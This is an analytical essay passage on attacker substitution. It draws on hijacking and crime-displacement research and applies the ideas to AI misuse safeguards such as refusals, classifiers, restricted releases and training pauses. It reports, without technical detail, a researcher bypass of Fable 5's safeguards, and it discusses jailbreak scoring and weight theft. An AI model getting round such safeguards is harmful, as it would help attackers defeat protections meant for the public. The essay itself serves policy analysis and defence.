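Most hijackers in the 1960s and 1970s were not terrorists. Many wanted a free flight to Cuba, and others wanted a ransom. Landes counted 18 attempts by people who demanded money and a parachute, and only the first succeeded. Someone who wants to reach Cuba has no obvious reason to kidnap a diplomat when airport security tightens, so the substitution rate could be high among terrorists and low among other hijackers.

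Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) separated the two groups in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*. They collected data on 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide from 1931 to 2003 and analysed the 826 best-documented ones, all before 1986. For each attempt, they modelled the time until the next one and whether it grew longer after new policies. Several measures, including the metal detectors, police at checkpoints and the agreement with Cuba, took effect within weeks of each other in early 1973, so they had to treat these as a single change.

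After that change, the rate of new non-terrorist hijackings fell by an estimated 63%. The rate of new terrorist hijackings fell by an estimated 47%, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. Dugan and colleagues conclude that the policies reduced non-terrorist hijackings but not terrorist ones.

However, the estimate for terrorists comes from 123 cases, against 700 for other hijackers, and is compatible with anything from a fall of about three quarters to a small rise. Dugan and colleagues tested the difference between the two estimates directly and found that it could easily have arisen by chance. They call the support for their hypothesis weak. The data are consistent with terrorists responding less than other hijackers, but also with both groups responding about equally.

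The US measures could also have directly stopped very few terrorist hijackings, because only five in the data began in the United States, though other countries gradually installed similar equipment. A better test would look at terrorist hijackings airport by airport as each country introduced screening.

Dugan and colleagues counted only hijackings, so their study can't provide a substitution rate either. They did find that new attempts came sooner after several successful hijackings close together. They also describe an earlier study by Holden of hijackings in the United States between 1968 and 1972, which estimated that each successful hijacking led on average to 0.75 further attempts if it was for transport and two if it was for extortion. Preventing one success may therefore also prevent its imitations, a benefit that works in the opposite direction to substitution and that the single-attempt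 formula leaves out.

Screening never closed the hijacking route completely. On 11 September 2001, terrorists hijacked four airliners and killed almost 3,000 people, as many as all transnational terrorism killed from 1988 through 2000 (Gaibulloev and Sandler 2019, *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*). The official US definition of a successful hijacking, which Dugan and colleagues used, would class those hijackings as unsuccessful because the hijackers didn't reach a destination and escape immediate arrest or death. An analyst who relied on that definition would misjudge what such attackers wanted and which defences might discourage them.

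### Whether the replacements were deadlier

Terrorist attacks vary greatly in size, so the harm from each replacement attack matters as well as the number of replacements. In the single-attempt example with full substitution, closing A cuts the chance of a successful attack from 10% to 8%. If a successful attack by route B kills 25% more people than one by route A, expected deaths don't fall. At a substitution rate of 50%, an attack by route B would have to be two and a half times as deadly to keep expected deaths from falling.

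The switches that Enders and Sandler found give some reason for concern. Assassinations rose after metal detectors were introduced and after embassies were strengthened, and an assassination is an attempt to kill, whereas many hijackings and barricade missions ended without a death. But the study counted incidents, so it doesn't show how many more people died.

Broader trends suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. According to the University of Alabama, Enders found that the share of transnational incidents with casualties rose from 20% to more than 40% between 1990 and 2000, and he expected the number of incidents to fall. If the share doubles, the number of incidents with casualties falls only if total incidents drop by more than half. Enders also told Bocchino that terrorists had moved from small bombs and incendiary devices to larger, deadlier bombs.

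Better defences may have contributed to this, but the terrorists were also changing. The US National Science Foundation reports that Enders and Sandler attribute the rise in deadliness partly to religious groups and amateurs, and partly to how governments respond. Gaibulloev and Sandler found that religious fundamentalists made up 14% of the groups in their sample that formed before 1990 and 30% of those that formed later. They describe the older left-wing groups as generally wanting to limit casualties and the fundamentalists as wanting to maximise them. That change in the mix of groups could entirely explain a rise in the average number of deaths, even if no group switched to a deadlier method.

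Later research has found that terrorists switch targets as well as methods. Brandt and Sandler reported in 2010 that as governments protected official and military targets better, terrorists increasingly attacked businesses and private individuals. In their review of research since 2001, Gaibulloev and Sandler conclude that many counterterrorism policies had unintended harmful effects because attacks moved elsewhere or the policies provoked a backlash. They think governments have relied too much on defences that deflect attacks. These studies don't give a general figure for how much deadlier a replacement attack is likely to be.

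### Reducing what attackers can spend

Drawing on his research, Enders told Bocchino that defences at particular targets do little, because terrorists look for the weakest link. He prefers measures that deprive them of weapons, money and recruits, since these reduce every kind of attack.

In the single-attempt example, halving the chance that the capability arises cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, whatever the substitution rate. Closing A reduces the risk more only if the substitution rate is below 62.5%. If Enders is right about one-for-one replacement, halving the chance of the capability removes two and a half times as much risk as closing A.

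But terrorists can also replace lost resources. Gaibulloev and Sandler describe how, when the United States and its allies moved against terrorist financing after 2001, groups soon found new income, including ransoms from kidnappings, and new ways to transfer money. If attackers replace half of what a defender takes away, a measure meant to halve their resources reduces them by only a quarter. The risk in the example then falls by 2.5 points, just 0.5 more than the 2 points from closing A with full substitution.

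Retaliation, which should discourage attacks by any method, has a poor record in the same data. The Reagan administration's "get tough" policy led to two laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986. Enders and Sandler found that the policy had no noticeable long-term effect on terrorist attacks against US interests.

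## How often crime moves elsewhere when it is blocked

Most research on whether terrorists switch methods goes back to one episode, the airport screening of the 1970s. Ordinary crime offers far more cases, and criminologists have checked hundreds of times whether burglaries, thefts and drug sales moved elsewhere after police or new locks blocked them in one place.

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette 2009), a guide for US police, lists five things a blocked offender can change: the place, the time, the target, the method or the type of offence. Other writers add a sixth form, in which a new offender takes over from one who has stopped. Guerette calls this replacement, because no offender has switched. The distinction matters less for total risk, because if the police arrest a drug dealer and another takes the same corner, the drugs still get sold.

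A measure can also have the opposite effect and reduce harm beyond the place or method it protects. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits. For example, burglars who hear about a crackdown may not know exactly which streets it covers, so they avoid neighbouring streets too.

### What 102 evaluations found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make crimes harder or less rewarding without reforming the people who commit them. They found 102 evaluations that allowed at least one check for side effects, and many allowed several, giving 574 observations in all. Signs of displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and signs of diffusion of benefits in 27%.

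Guerette's guide breaks down 572 of these observations.

| What changes | Example | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place | A drug market moves a few streets away | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | A burglar takes up shoplifting | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Thieves avoid cars with steering locks and take older ones | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | A burglar who can't get in at the back tries the front | 49 | 22% | 12% |
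| Time | Thieves wait until the patrol goes home | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Nearly half the checks were for crime moving to another place, which is the easiest change to detect because a researcher only has to count crimes in the surrounding streets. Changes of time are harder to detect, since a family that comes back from a week's holiday to a burgled house, for example, can't say which night it happened. Changes of method are the closest thing in the table to an attacker taking another route, and researchers had checked for them only 49 times.

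Some displacement does not appear in the data. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes in *The Evidence on Displacement* that offenders may move to another police force's territory, or to crimes that victims seldom report or that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. CREST notes in *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* that few evaluations focus on side effects.

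The 26% is the share of checks that found evidence "consistent with" displacement, in the wording of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*. It is not a substitution rate, because a check counts the same whether two burglaries moved next door or two hundred did. The page also warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak for a confident conclusion.

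Crime may also rise nearby for reasons unrelated to the measure. In Newport News, Virginia, people suspected that a street-corner marijuana market had moved after the police closed it. But the market at the suspected new location was smaller, sold heroin, and had none of the old dealers.

### How to calculate a net estimate

To get something closer to a substitution rate, a researcher needs crime counts from before and after the measure in three areas: the target area, a buffer around it where displaced crime would most likely go, and a comparison area far enough away to be unaffected. The comparison area indicates how crime would have changed without the measure. The figures below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE*, which uses a police project in a deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire, England, as its example.

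| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after | Expected without the project | Prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 207 | 110 | 213.7 | 103.7 |
| Buffer | 178 | 157 | 183.8 | 26.8 |
| Comparison | 308 | 318 | | |

Crime in the comparison area rose by about 3%, so the expected figures are the earlier counts plus 3%. The project prevented about 104 crimes in the target area and 27 in the buffer, or 131 altogether. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

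26.8 / 103.7 = 0.26

which criminologists call the weighted displacement quotient. (The Center prints it as 0.411, but its own counts give 0.26.) A positive quotient indicates diffusion, and here the neighbouring streets gained about a quarter as much as the target. A quotient of −0.4 would mean that 40 crimes appeared in the buffer for every 100 prevented in the target, a substitution rate of 40%. Below −1, displacement has wiped out the gain.

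Only 13 of the 102 evaluations had the data for this calculation, and only for displacement to other places. In those 13, when displacement happened, it was smaller on average than the reduction in the target area, and diffusion was slightly more common than displacement.

The quotient depends on where the researcher draws the buffer, since a small one misses crime that moved further and a large one includes so much unrelated crime that the effect is hard to see. It becomes erratic when crime in the target area hardly changed, because the calculation then divides by a number near zero. It also counts all crimes equally, whatever harm they do. Guerette calls displacement benign if the new crimes do less harm than the old ones, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and malign if they do more.

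### Reviews of policing

Guerette and Bowers left out evaluations of targeted police tactics. Bowers later led a meta-analysis of those evaluations, *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (2011), which pooled the effect sizes from the 16 studies with usable data. Pooling can reveal effects that small studies miss individually. Crime generally fell where the police concentrated their efforts, and the surrounding areas were at least as likely to benefit as to suffer.

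Another team reviewed 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas, which are too large for a buffer of a street or two to help. In a meta-analysis of 20 of these studies, crime fell significantly in the target areas, and there was no significant evidence of displacement or diffusion around them.

These reviews agree, but they are not fully independent because some evaluations appear in more than one of them. The evidence is also nearly all about crime near the protected area.

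Researchers have rarely asked offenders what they did after police blocked their crimes. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2006) did so in *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*, a controlled study designed to look for displacement. Police cracked down on street markets for drugs and prostitution in Jersey City, New Jersey, and conditions improved in neighbouring areas too. Some offenders said they wouldn't work elsewhere because other offenders controlled those streets. These accounts are better evidence than a crime count because they include a reason, but offenders willing to talk to researchers may not represent the rest.

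### The experiment in Bogotá

The main challenge to this reassuring picture comes from an experiment in Bogotá, Colombia. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment, which covered 1,919 high-crime streets. In 2016 the city let researchers choose at random which streets would get more police patrols, better city services, both or neither. For eight months, police increased patrols on 756 of the streets from 92 minutes a day to 169. The city improved services such as lighting and cleaning on 201.

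Blattman and colleagues looked for displacement by comparing untreated streets close to treated ones with untreated streets further away. They estimated that the programme prevented only about 100 crimes on the treated streets. But reported crime across the city rose by about 800, or 2%. Property crimes rose by 990 and violent crimes fell by 177.

Taken at face value, these figures mean about 900 extra crimes nearby, or nine for every crime prevented. Displacement at that rate is implausible, because people who gave up one crime would have had to commit nine others. Chance probably accounts for much of the total, and Blattman and colleagues report that their margin of error includes no change.

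They are more confident that the programme didn't cut crime in the city by more than 2% to 3%. This is weak evidence against diffusion, because the city had treated only about 880 of its 136,984 streets. If benefits had spread as they did in Lancashire, the programme would have prevented about 126 crimes instead of 100. That would have cut the city's crime by 0.3%, which is too little for the experiment to detect.

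The difference between property crime and violent crime is the more useful finding, because it was statistically significant even though neither change was significant by itself. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a patrol can permanently end a fight because the anger passes, while a thief who still wants money can steal on the next street. They cite similar displacement in Mexico, where drug trafficking moved to nearby municipalities after enforcement increased, and in India, where drunk drivers took other roads when police set up checkpoints.

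Blattman and colleagues also make a fair criticism of the earlier research on concentrated policing. Half the studies had fewer than 30 treated places, and some measured crime only in the nearest block or two, or only after the extra patrols had ended. A slight rise spread over thousands of streets would not show up in such a study. Blattman and colleagues think the combined margin of error of these studies is wide enough to include large harmful side effects.

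There is good evidence that crime blocked in one place seldom moves in full to nearby areas. The evidence that it doesn't move farther away, or that crime for profit doesn't move, is much weaker.

### Stolen motorcycles and the helmet law

Most of these studies look at whether crime moves from one place to another. An attacker who changes routes is more like a thief who changes what he steals, and West Germany provided an unusually clean test of whether thieves do that.

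West Germany required riders of the more powerful motorcycles to wear helmets from 1976, and extended the rule to smaller ones in 1978. Riders faced no penalty for ignoring it, and motorcycle thefts didn't change. In August 1980 the police began to issue on-the-spot fines. A thief who came across an unlocked motorcycle now needed a helmet with him to avoid standing out to the police. By 1986 the theft rate was less than 40% of its 1980 level, and thieves took about 100,000 fewer motorcycles a year (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, 1989).

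Mayhew and colleagues then checked whether thieves had switched to cars or bicycles, which could also serve for a joyride or a trip home late at night. Annual car thefts rose by only 6,000 over the period, about as much as they had risen in the years before the fines. Even if all the extra car thefts were displaced motorcycle thefts, the substitution rate would be 6%. Bicycle thefts rose at first but ended more than 50,000 below the 1980 level, though better locks and a change in insurance may have contributed to the fall.

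Thefts of everything else rose by 21%, from 1.86 million to 2.26 million. Mayhew and colleagues reasonably use this to show that thieves in general weren't becoming scarcer, but the 400,000 additional thefts could include many by former motorcycle thieves. They assumed that a person who wants to ride somewhere won't turn to stealing from shops, which can't be confirmed from the statistics.

By contrast, when Britain required steering locks on new cars from 1971, thieves took more of the older cars that had none. An old car gave the thief the same thing for the same effort. The helmet rule left no such alternative, because it applied to nearly every motorcycle at once. It removed something that all the variants of a route needed, whereas steering locks closed only one of several close variants.

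### Why displacement is usually partial

Mayhew and colleagues expect displacement when another offence serves the same purpose without much more risk or effort. They suggest that a stockbroker who can no longer profit from insider trading is unlikely to take up mugging.

The most obvious reason that blocked crime doesn't always move elsewhere is that moving takes effort. A casual shoplifter won't cross town just because the local supermarket has hired a guard. After the authorities closed streets and stepped up policing around a prostitution market in London, many of the women left the trade, which they had entered as an easy way to make money. In interviews that Bennett and Wright published in 1984, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another target if something stopped them.

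Skill also limits switching. People learn particular kinds of crime from friends and practice, and someone who can snatch a bag may not know how to forge a cheque.

Many crimes happen because somebody came across an easy chance and would otherwise have done nothing. A fall of more than 60% in motorcycle theft suggests that most of the thieves were of this kind. Removing an easy chance can work even when the motive is strong. When Britain replaced its poisonous household gas with a safer kind to provide cheaper fuel, suicides fell substantially, so many people in the worst distress did not turn to another method.

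Offenders also know less than a rational choice model might assume. They know the streets around their home, their workplace and their friends' houses, and crime that does move tends to stay near those places. They often overestimate how far a new measure reaches, which is one source of diffusion.

Harm can fall even when offenders change methods. After one scheme restricted access to the backs of houses, burglars began to get in at the front more often, and this shift took some time to appear. Burglary in the area still dropped substantially.

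### A determined and capable attacker

These figures are averages over many offenders, most of whom are not very determined. Suppose a defence blocks 90 opportunists and 10 determined offenders, and nine people from each group try something else. A researcher would measure a substitution rate of 18%, but if only the determined offenders could cause a catastrophe, the rate that matters is 90%. In the example of an attacker with a single attempt, closing route A removes about 8.6 points of risk at 18% but only 2.8 points at 90%.

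Some crime doesn't move elsewhere when it is blocked because the offender was only taking an easy opportunity. That reason doesn't apply to someone who spends months preparing a catastrophe. Similarly, Mayhew and colleagues expected that helmet laws would not stop professional motorcycle thieves, who would simply buy a helmet.

Extra effort would deter someone trying to cause a catastrophe much less than it deters a shoplifter, because the goal is worth far more to them. It could still use up their money or helpers, as it can for a terrorist group, so making a route harder may reduce the number of attempts.

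Closing one route may end the plans of a group that is skilled at only one method, but an attacker with broad abilities can switch to another. Switching still takes time. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, even highly motivated offenders have to scout new territory or learn new techniques after their usual ones are blocked. The delay gives defenders a chance to find them or to close the next route before they are ready.

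According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, when British police introduced the breathalyser, drink-driving fell by more than the real risk of getting caught could justify, then rose again as drivers learned that the police seldom stopped anyone. Ordinary drivers worked this out by accident, and an attacker who tests the defences on purpose should find out sooner. A defender therefore shouldn't count on an attacker's limited knowledge to produce a diffusion of benefits.

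The last reason is that the other routes are sometimes much less likely to succeed, whatever the attacker's character. If B and D would each succeed only 5% of the time once the capability existed, closing A would remove 9 of the 10 points of risk even if every attacker switched.

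## People who use AI to attack and what blocking one use achieves

An AI company that makes its model refuse to help with a cyberattack closes one route, much as an airport does by installing metal detectors. The attacker can still try another model, turn to another kind of harm, or carry on without AI. The refusal achieves little if one of these works nearly as well.

For someone who will make one attempt whatever happens,

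gain from blocking a model = chance of success with that model − chance of success with the best means left

AI researchers call a model's advantage over the alternatives its "uplift". If some people give up when the model refuses, the gain from refusing is larger, as it was for the attacker who could make only one attempt by route A, B or D.

### What a blocked user can switch to

Suppose an attacker succeeds 10% of the time with any of three companies' models, 4% with the best open-weight model, and 1% without AI. Suppose also that a blocked attacker always switches to the best remaining option. These numbers are invented.

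| Who blocks attackers | Best means left | Chance of success | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Any leading model | 10% | |
| One company | Another leading model | 10% | 0 points |
| Two companies | The third leading model | 10% | 0 points |
| All three companies | The open-weight model | 4% | 6 points |
| All three, and nobody can get an open-weight model | No AI | 1% | 9 points |

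Each company can truthfully say that its safeguards make no difference while the other two have none, but the three companies' safeguards together remove 6 of the 10 points. The funder who turned down A, B and D made the same mistake by judging each one alone.

The leading company's safeguards reduce risk the most, but only while its lead lasts. If its model gave attackers a 15% chance of success and the others still gave 10%, blocking that model alone would remove 5 percentage points.

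Open-weight models limit what all of this can achieve. People who run one on their own computers can remove its refusals, and its maker can't take it back, so it matters how far these models lag behind the leading ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is a rough guide to the lag because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, though some Chinese models are closed, so the open ones could be further behind. On that estimate, attackers will probably be able to use a model that matches today's leading ones, without any safeguards, within a year or so.

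The lag depends partly on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are starting to fall behind as a result. Blocking distillation doesn't stop any attack directly, but it keeps the model an attacker would switch to weaker for longer.

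Whether a blocked attacker switches to another kind of harm depends on what they want. An extortionist who can't get help breaking into a company's network might try fraud, which also brings in money, but fraud wouldn't help someone who wants to kill thousands of people. Criminologists found that lack of skill keeps many offenders from changing methods. This obstacle may be weaker for people who use AI, because a general-purpose model can supply skills in many fields.

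Attackers differ most in how well they would do without AI. Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. An intelligence agency that employs such experts loses less than a beginner does when the model refuses to help.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, because of its hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes this programme, Project Glasswing, as "differential access", in which defenders get a more capable tool than everyone else.

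How much weaker the alternative is depends on the task. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a flaw in software from writing code that exploits it. An attacker needs to do both. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead of the trend.

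Mythos Preview's lead over other models was much less clear in finding flaws. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI tools had already checked, received results from Mythos Preview, they got one minor flaw and four false alarms. So the restriction mainly withheld the ability to exploit flaws. That was probably the right ability to withhold, since an attacker needs both and other models could already find flaws.

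The restriction was always going to be temporary. If progress stayed on trend, typical leading models would match Mythos Preview in early November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that other leading companies have made similar announcements.

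A temporary closure can still have a permanent effect if defenders use the time to repair flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Once an organisation repairs a flaw, no attacker can use it there, whichever model they have. But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In that case, the funding would explain part of the effect that seems to come from the restriction.

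### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a slightly stronger model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of defenders. Fable 5 used the same underlying model and went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain flagged requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than simply refusing them.

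This means the defender chooses what a blocked user gets instead. On CyScenarioBench, a test of completing cyber tasks from start to finish, Epoch AI reports that Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 16.6%. According to Anthropic's system card, a technical report on its models, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers catch them. If so, the safeguard lowers the success rate on this test by about 20 percentage points, to about 17%, which anyone could get from Opus 4.8 anyway.

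Offering a fallback instead of refusing may also keep some attackers from switching to a downloaded model, where Anthropic can't see them. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, so it can still see attackers who accept the weaker answer.

The safeguards on biology were broader because attackers had worse alternatives to Fable 5. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. This mostly affected harmless users, such as people asking about their lab results. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which in its tests cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests on virology, toxicology and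 molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for much of their work.

A classifier can be worthwhile even if most of the people it blocks are patients and students, provided it rarely misses an attacker, but the reduction in risk has to be weighed against the help those harmless users lose. If attackers have a substitute nearly as good as the AI, blocking them reduces risk by almost nothing, and the harmless users still lose that help.

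### "Other models can do it too"

The argument over substitutes became public three days after Fable 5's release. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass its safeguards and get it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

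Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the capability in the report was "widely available from other models". Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from a Chinese company known for open-weight releases, could all find the same flaws. Every model that Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government had lifted the controls on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

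If Anthropic's tests are right, shutting off Fable 5 did nothing to stop people from using AI to find those particular flaws, because Anthropic's Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout.

That doesn't fully settle whether the government had reason to worry. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in the answer, and its comparison covered what the Amazon researchers had got out of the model, whereas an official might have cared more about whether a trick that worked on minor flaws would work on serious ones. The evidence on that question also favoured Anthropic, though less decisively. Outside experts and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Government testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. But Anthropic expects that someone will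 eventually find a universal jailbreak.

The larger difficulty is that every company can make the same argument. Each of the three in the table can point to the other two, and if regulators accept that from all of them, attackers keep their 10%. The argument is a good reason not to punish one company alone, but a poor one for leaving everyone's safeguards as they are. Anthropic's own proposal, that strong rules should apply equally to all the leading developers, follows from the same arithmetic. Equal rules still wouldn't cover the open-weight models already on people's computers.

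### Finding out how often attackers change models

None of this gives a substitution rate. The reports AI companies publish on accounts they have banned for misuse don't give one either, because a company can see only its own service. When a banned hacker stops using Claude, Anthropic can't tell whether the hacker gave up, opened an account with a competitor or downloaded a model. Landes had the same difficulty when he counted only hijackings.

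The number of bans is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. One person with ten accounts looks like ten attackers, and careful attackers may never appear in the count. A company that improves its detection will ban more people even if fewer are trying to attack.

A better estimate of the substitution rate would need several companies to compare what they know about the same attackers, or a government to do it for them. Anthropic has promised to give US officials its threat reports before it publishes them. If its competitors did the same, officials could look for groups that disappear from one service and soon turn up on another. They would not see groups that switched to downloaded models until those groups attacked someone, so the result would only be a lower limit.

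Until someone measures how often blocked attackers switch to another model, an analyst has to borrow a rate from elsewhere. Switching models usually takes less effort than switching from hijacking to kidnapping, because the attacker can often paste the same request into another website. That suggests a higher rate than most studies of crime have found, at least when a similar model is available.

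### One use, a bottleneck or the capability itself

A defender can act against a single use of AI, a step that many uses require, or the capability that makes all of them possible.

In response to the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. This closes one very narrow route well, but it doesn't affect someone using a different technique.

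The company's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks takes this into account. Two of its four criteria closely match ideas from earlier in this subject. "Capability gain" measures how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models, which is the gain formula at the start of this section. "Breadth" measures how many different attacks the same trick makes possible, from a narrow jailbreak that reopens one route to a universal one that reopens many at once, like a river that floods both doors of the house. The other two criteria are how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack and how easily other people could find it.

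One weakness of the scale is that a jailbreak's "capability gain" will fall as other models improve, even if the jailbreak stays just as dangerous. A jailbreak that scores high in June could score low in December because three competitors have released models that can do the same thing.

Bottlenecks are obstacles that attackers face whichever model they use. One is the need for unrepaired software, since an attack that depends on a flaw fails once the flaw is fixed. Another is the need to buy DNA from companies that make it to order, which can check who is buying what. In the table's example, if defenders halve the success rate of every method, the attacker with a leading model succeeds 5% of the time instead of 10%, even without safeguards on any model. Adding safeguards on all three leading models cuts the rate to 2%. That is a drop of 3 points, compared with 6 if safeguards were the only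 measure, so each measure makes the other less valuable.

A model's safeguards depend on the secrecy of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copied the weights of Mythos 5 could run the model without any of the classifiers, so all of the safeguards would fail at once, however many layers there were. This is a strong reason to protect the weights before adding another classifier.

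Acting on the capability means not training a more powerful model, or not letting people use it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and that it limited the use of one model inside the company while it strengthened its monitoring. During such a pause, attackers can't use the new model's advantage over the best public one, but they can still use the public models and anything a competitor releases in the meantime.

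### A six-week delay worth two or three days

Limits on a capability affect every use that depends on it, but substitution can still weaken them because the people who build AI can switch too. If one project stops, they can put their effort into another, and if one company stops, its competitors can carry on.

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The next day, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gave an estimate of the effect from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Using its model, the group estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues. Lifland thinks the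 model slightly underestimates the effect.

Six weeks is 42 days, so a net delay of two to three days means that other work makes up for 93% to 95% of the original delay. This is a substitution rate for research, where nobody is trying to get round a defence.

In the running example, suppose the capability behind A, B and D is equally likely to arrive at any time in the decade. A delay of two and a half days then lowers the decade's risk by about 0.01 percentage points. A delay of the full six weeks would lower it by 0.18 points, while closing A lowers it by 4.2 points.

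Judging the pause only by those days would be unfair to Anthropic. Amodei says the pause is mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. If the six weeks keep a thief from copying the next model, they will have protected every safeguard on it, a benefit the forecast doesn't measure.

In the same announcement, Anthropic says it will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop further models. The group estimates that if AI developers kept to this wait throughout the period in which AI speeds up AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait is a third as long as the training delay but has several times the effect in the group's model. It would hold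 up later progress because it would apply to each new model, and those models would otherwise help build their successors.

Amodei suggests a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the first of the same two milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. The group calls that assumption generous. All of these estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

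Competitors are a harder problem than other projects within one company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Criminologists would call this replacement, as when a new dealer takes over a corner. Lifland accepts that China could catch up, but he thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to reach an agreement with China. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Amodei also wants international coordination, but Lifland complains that the essay gives it little space.

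Both positions depend on how much of the paused American work Chinese companies would replace. If those companies are six to twelve months behind, a two-month American pause would probably let them close part of the gap without taking the lead. A three-year pause would almost certainly give them the lead unless China had agreed to slow down too.

### Defending the targets

If capable models will spread whatever companies do, it makes sense to put more effort into protecting what attackers would target. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argue that a model often lacks the information to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one, because the difference lies in what the user does afterwards. A fraudulent email, for example, can look just like a real one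 from a bank. They would therefore rely mainly on defences such as email filters and secure software, which also work against attackers who don't use AI.

A safeguard that stops an attacker from looking for flaws can also stop a small company from finding its own. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 supports this. Its engineers had to block requests that were probably innocent to catch the dangerous ones, and by the company's account, the bypass that led the government to act had allowed only routine defensive work.

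Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They say it "must become central" but still want a broad range of other defences.

Software repairs and email filters keep working when an attacker switches to another AI model, while a classifier on one model may not. This largely supports the case for defenses outside the model. Recovery measures are even harder for an attacker to get around. If a hospital can restore its records from a backup within an hour, how the attacker got in matters much less.

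One reply, in Amodei's essay, is that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards. This is true of a particular system but less convincing for the world as a whole, because an attacker can choose the system with the weakest safeguards. Amodei also expects carefully built AI to be among the best tools for defence, and advocates of resilience largely agree.

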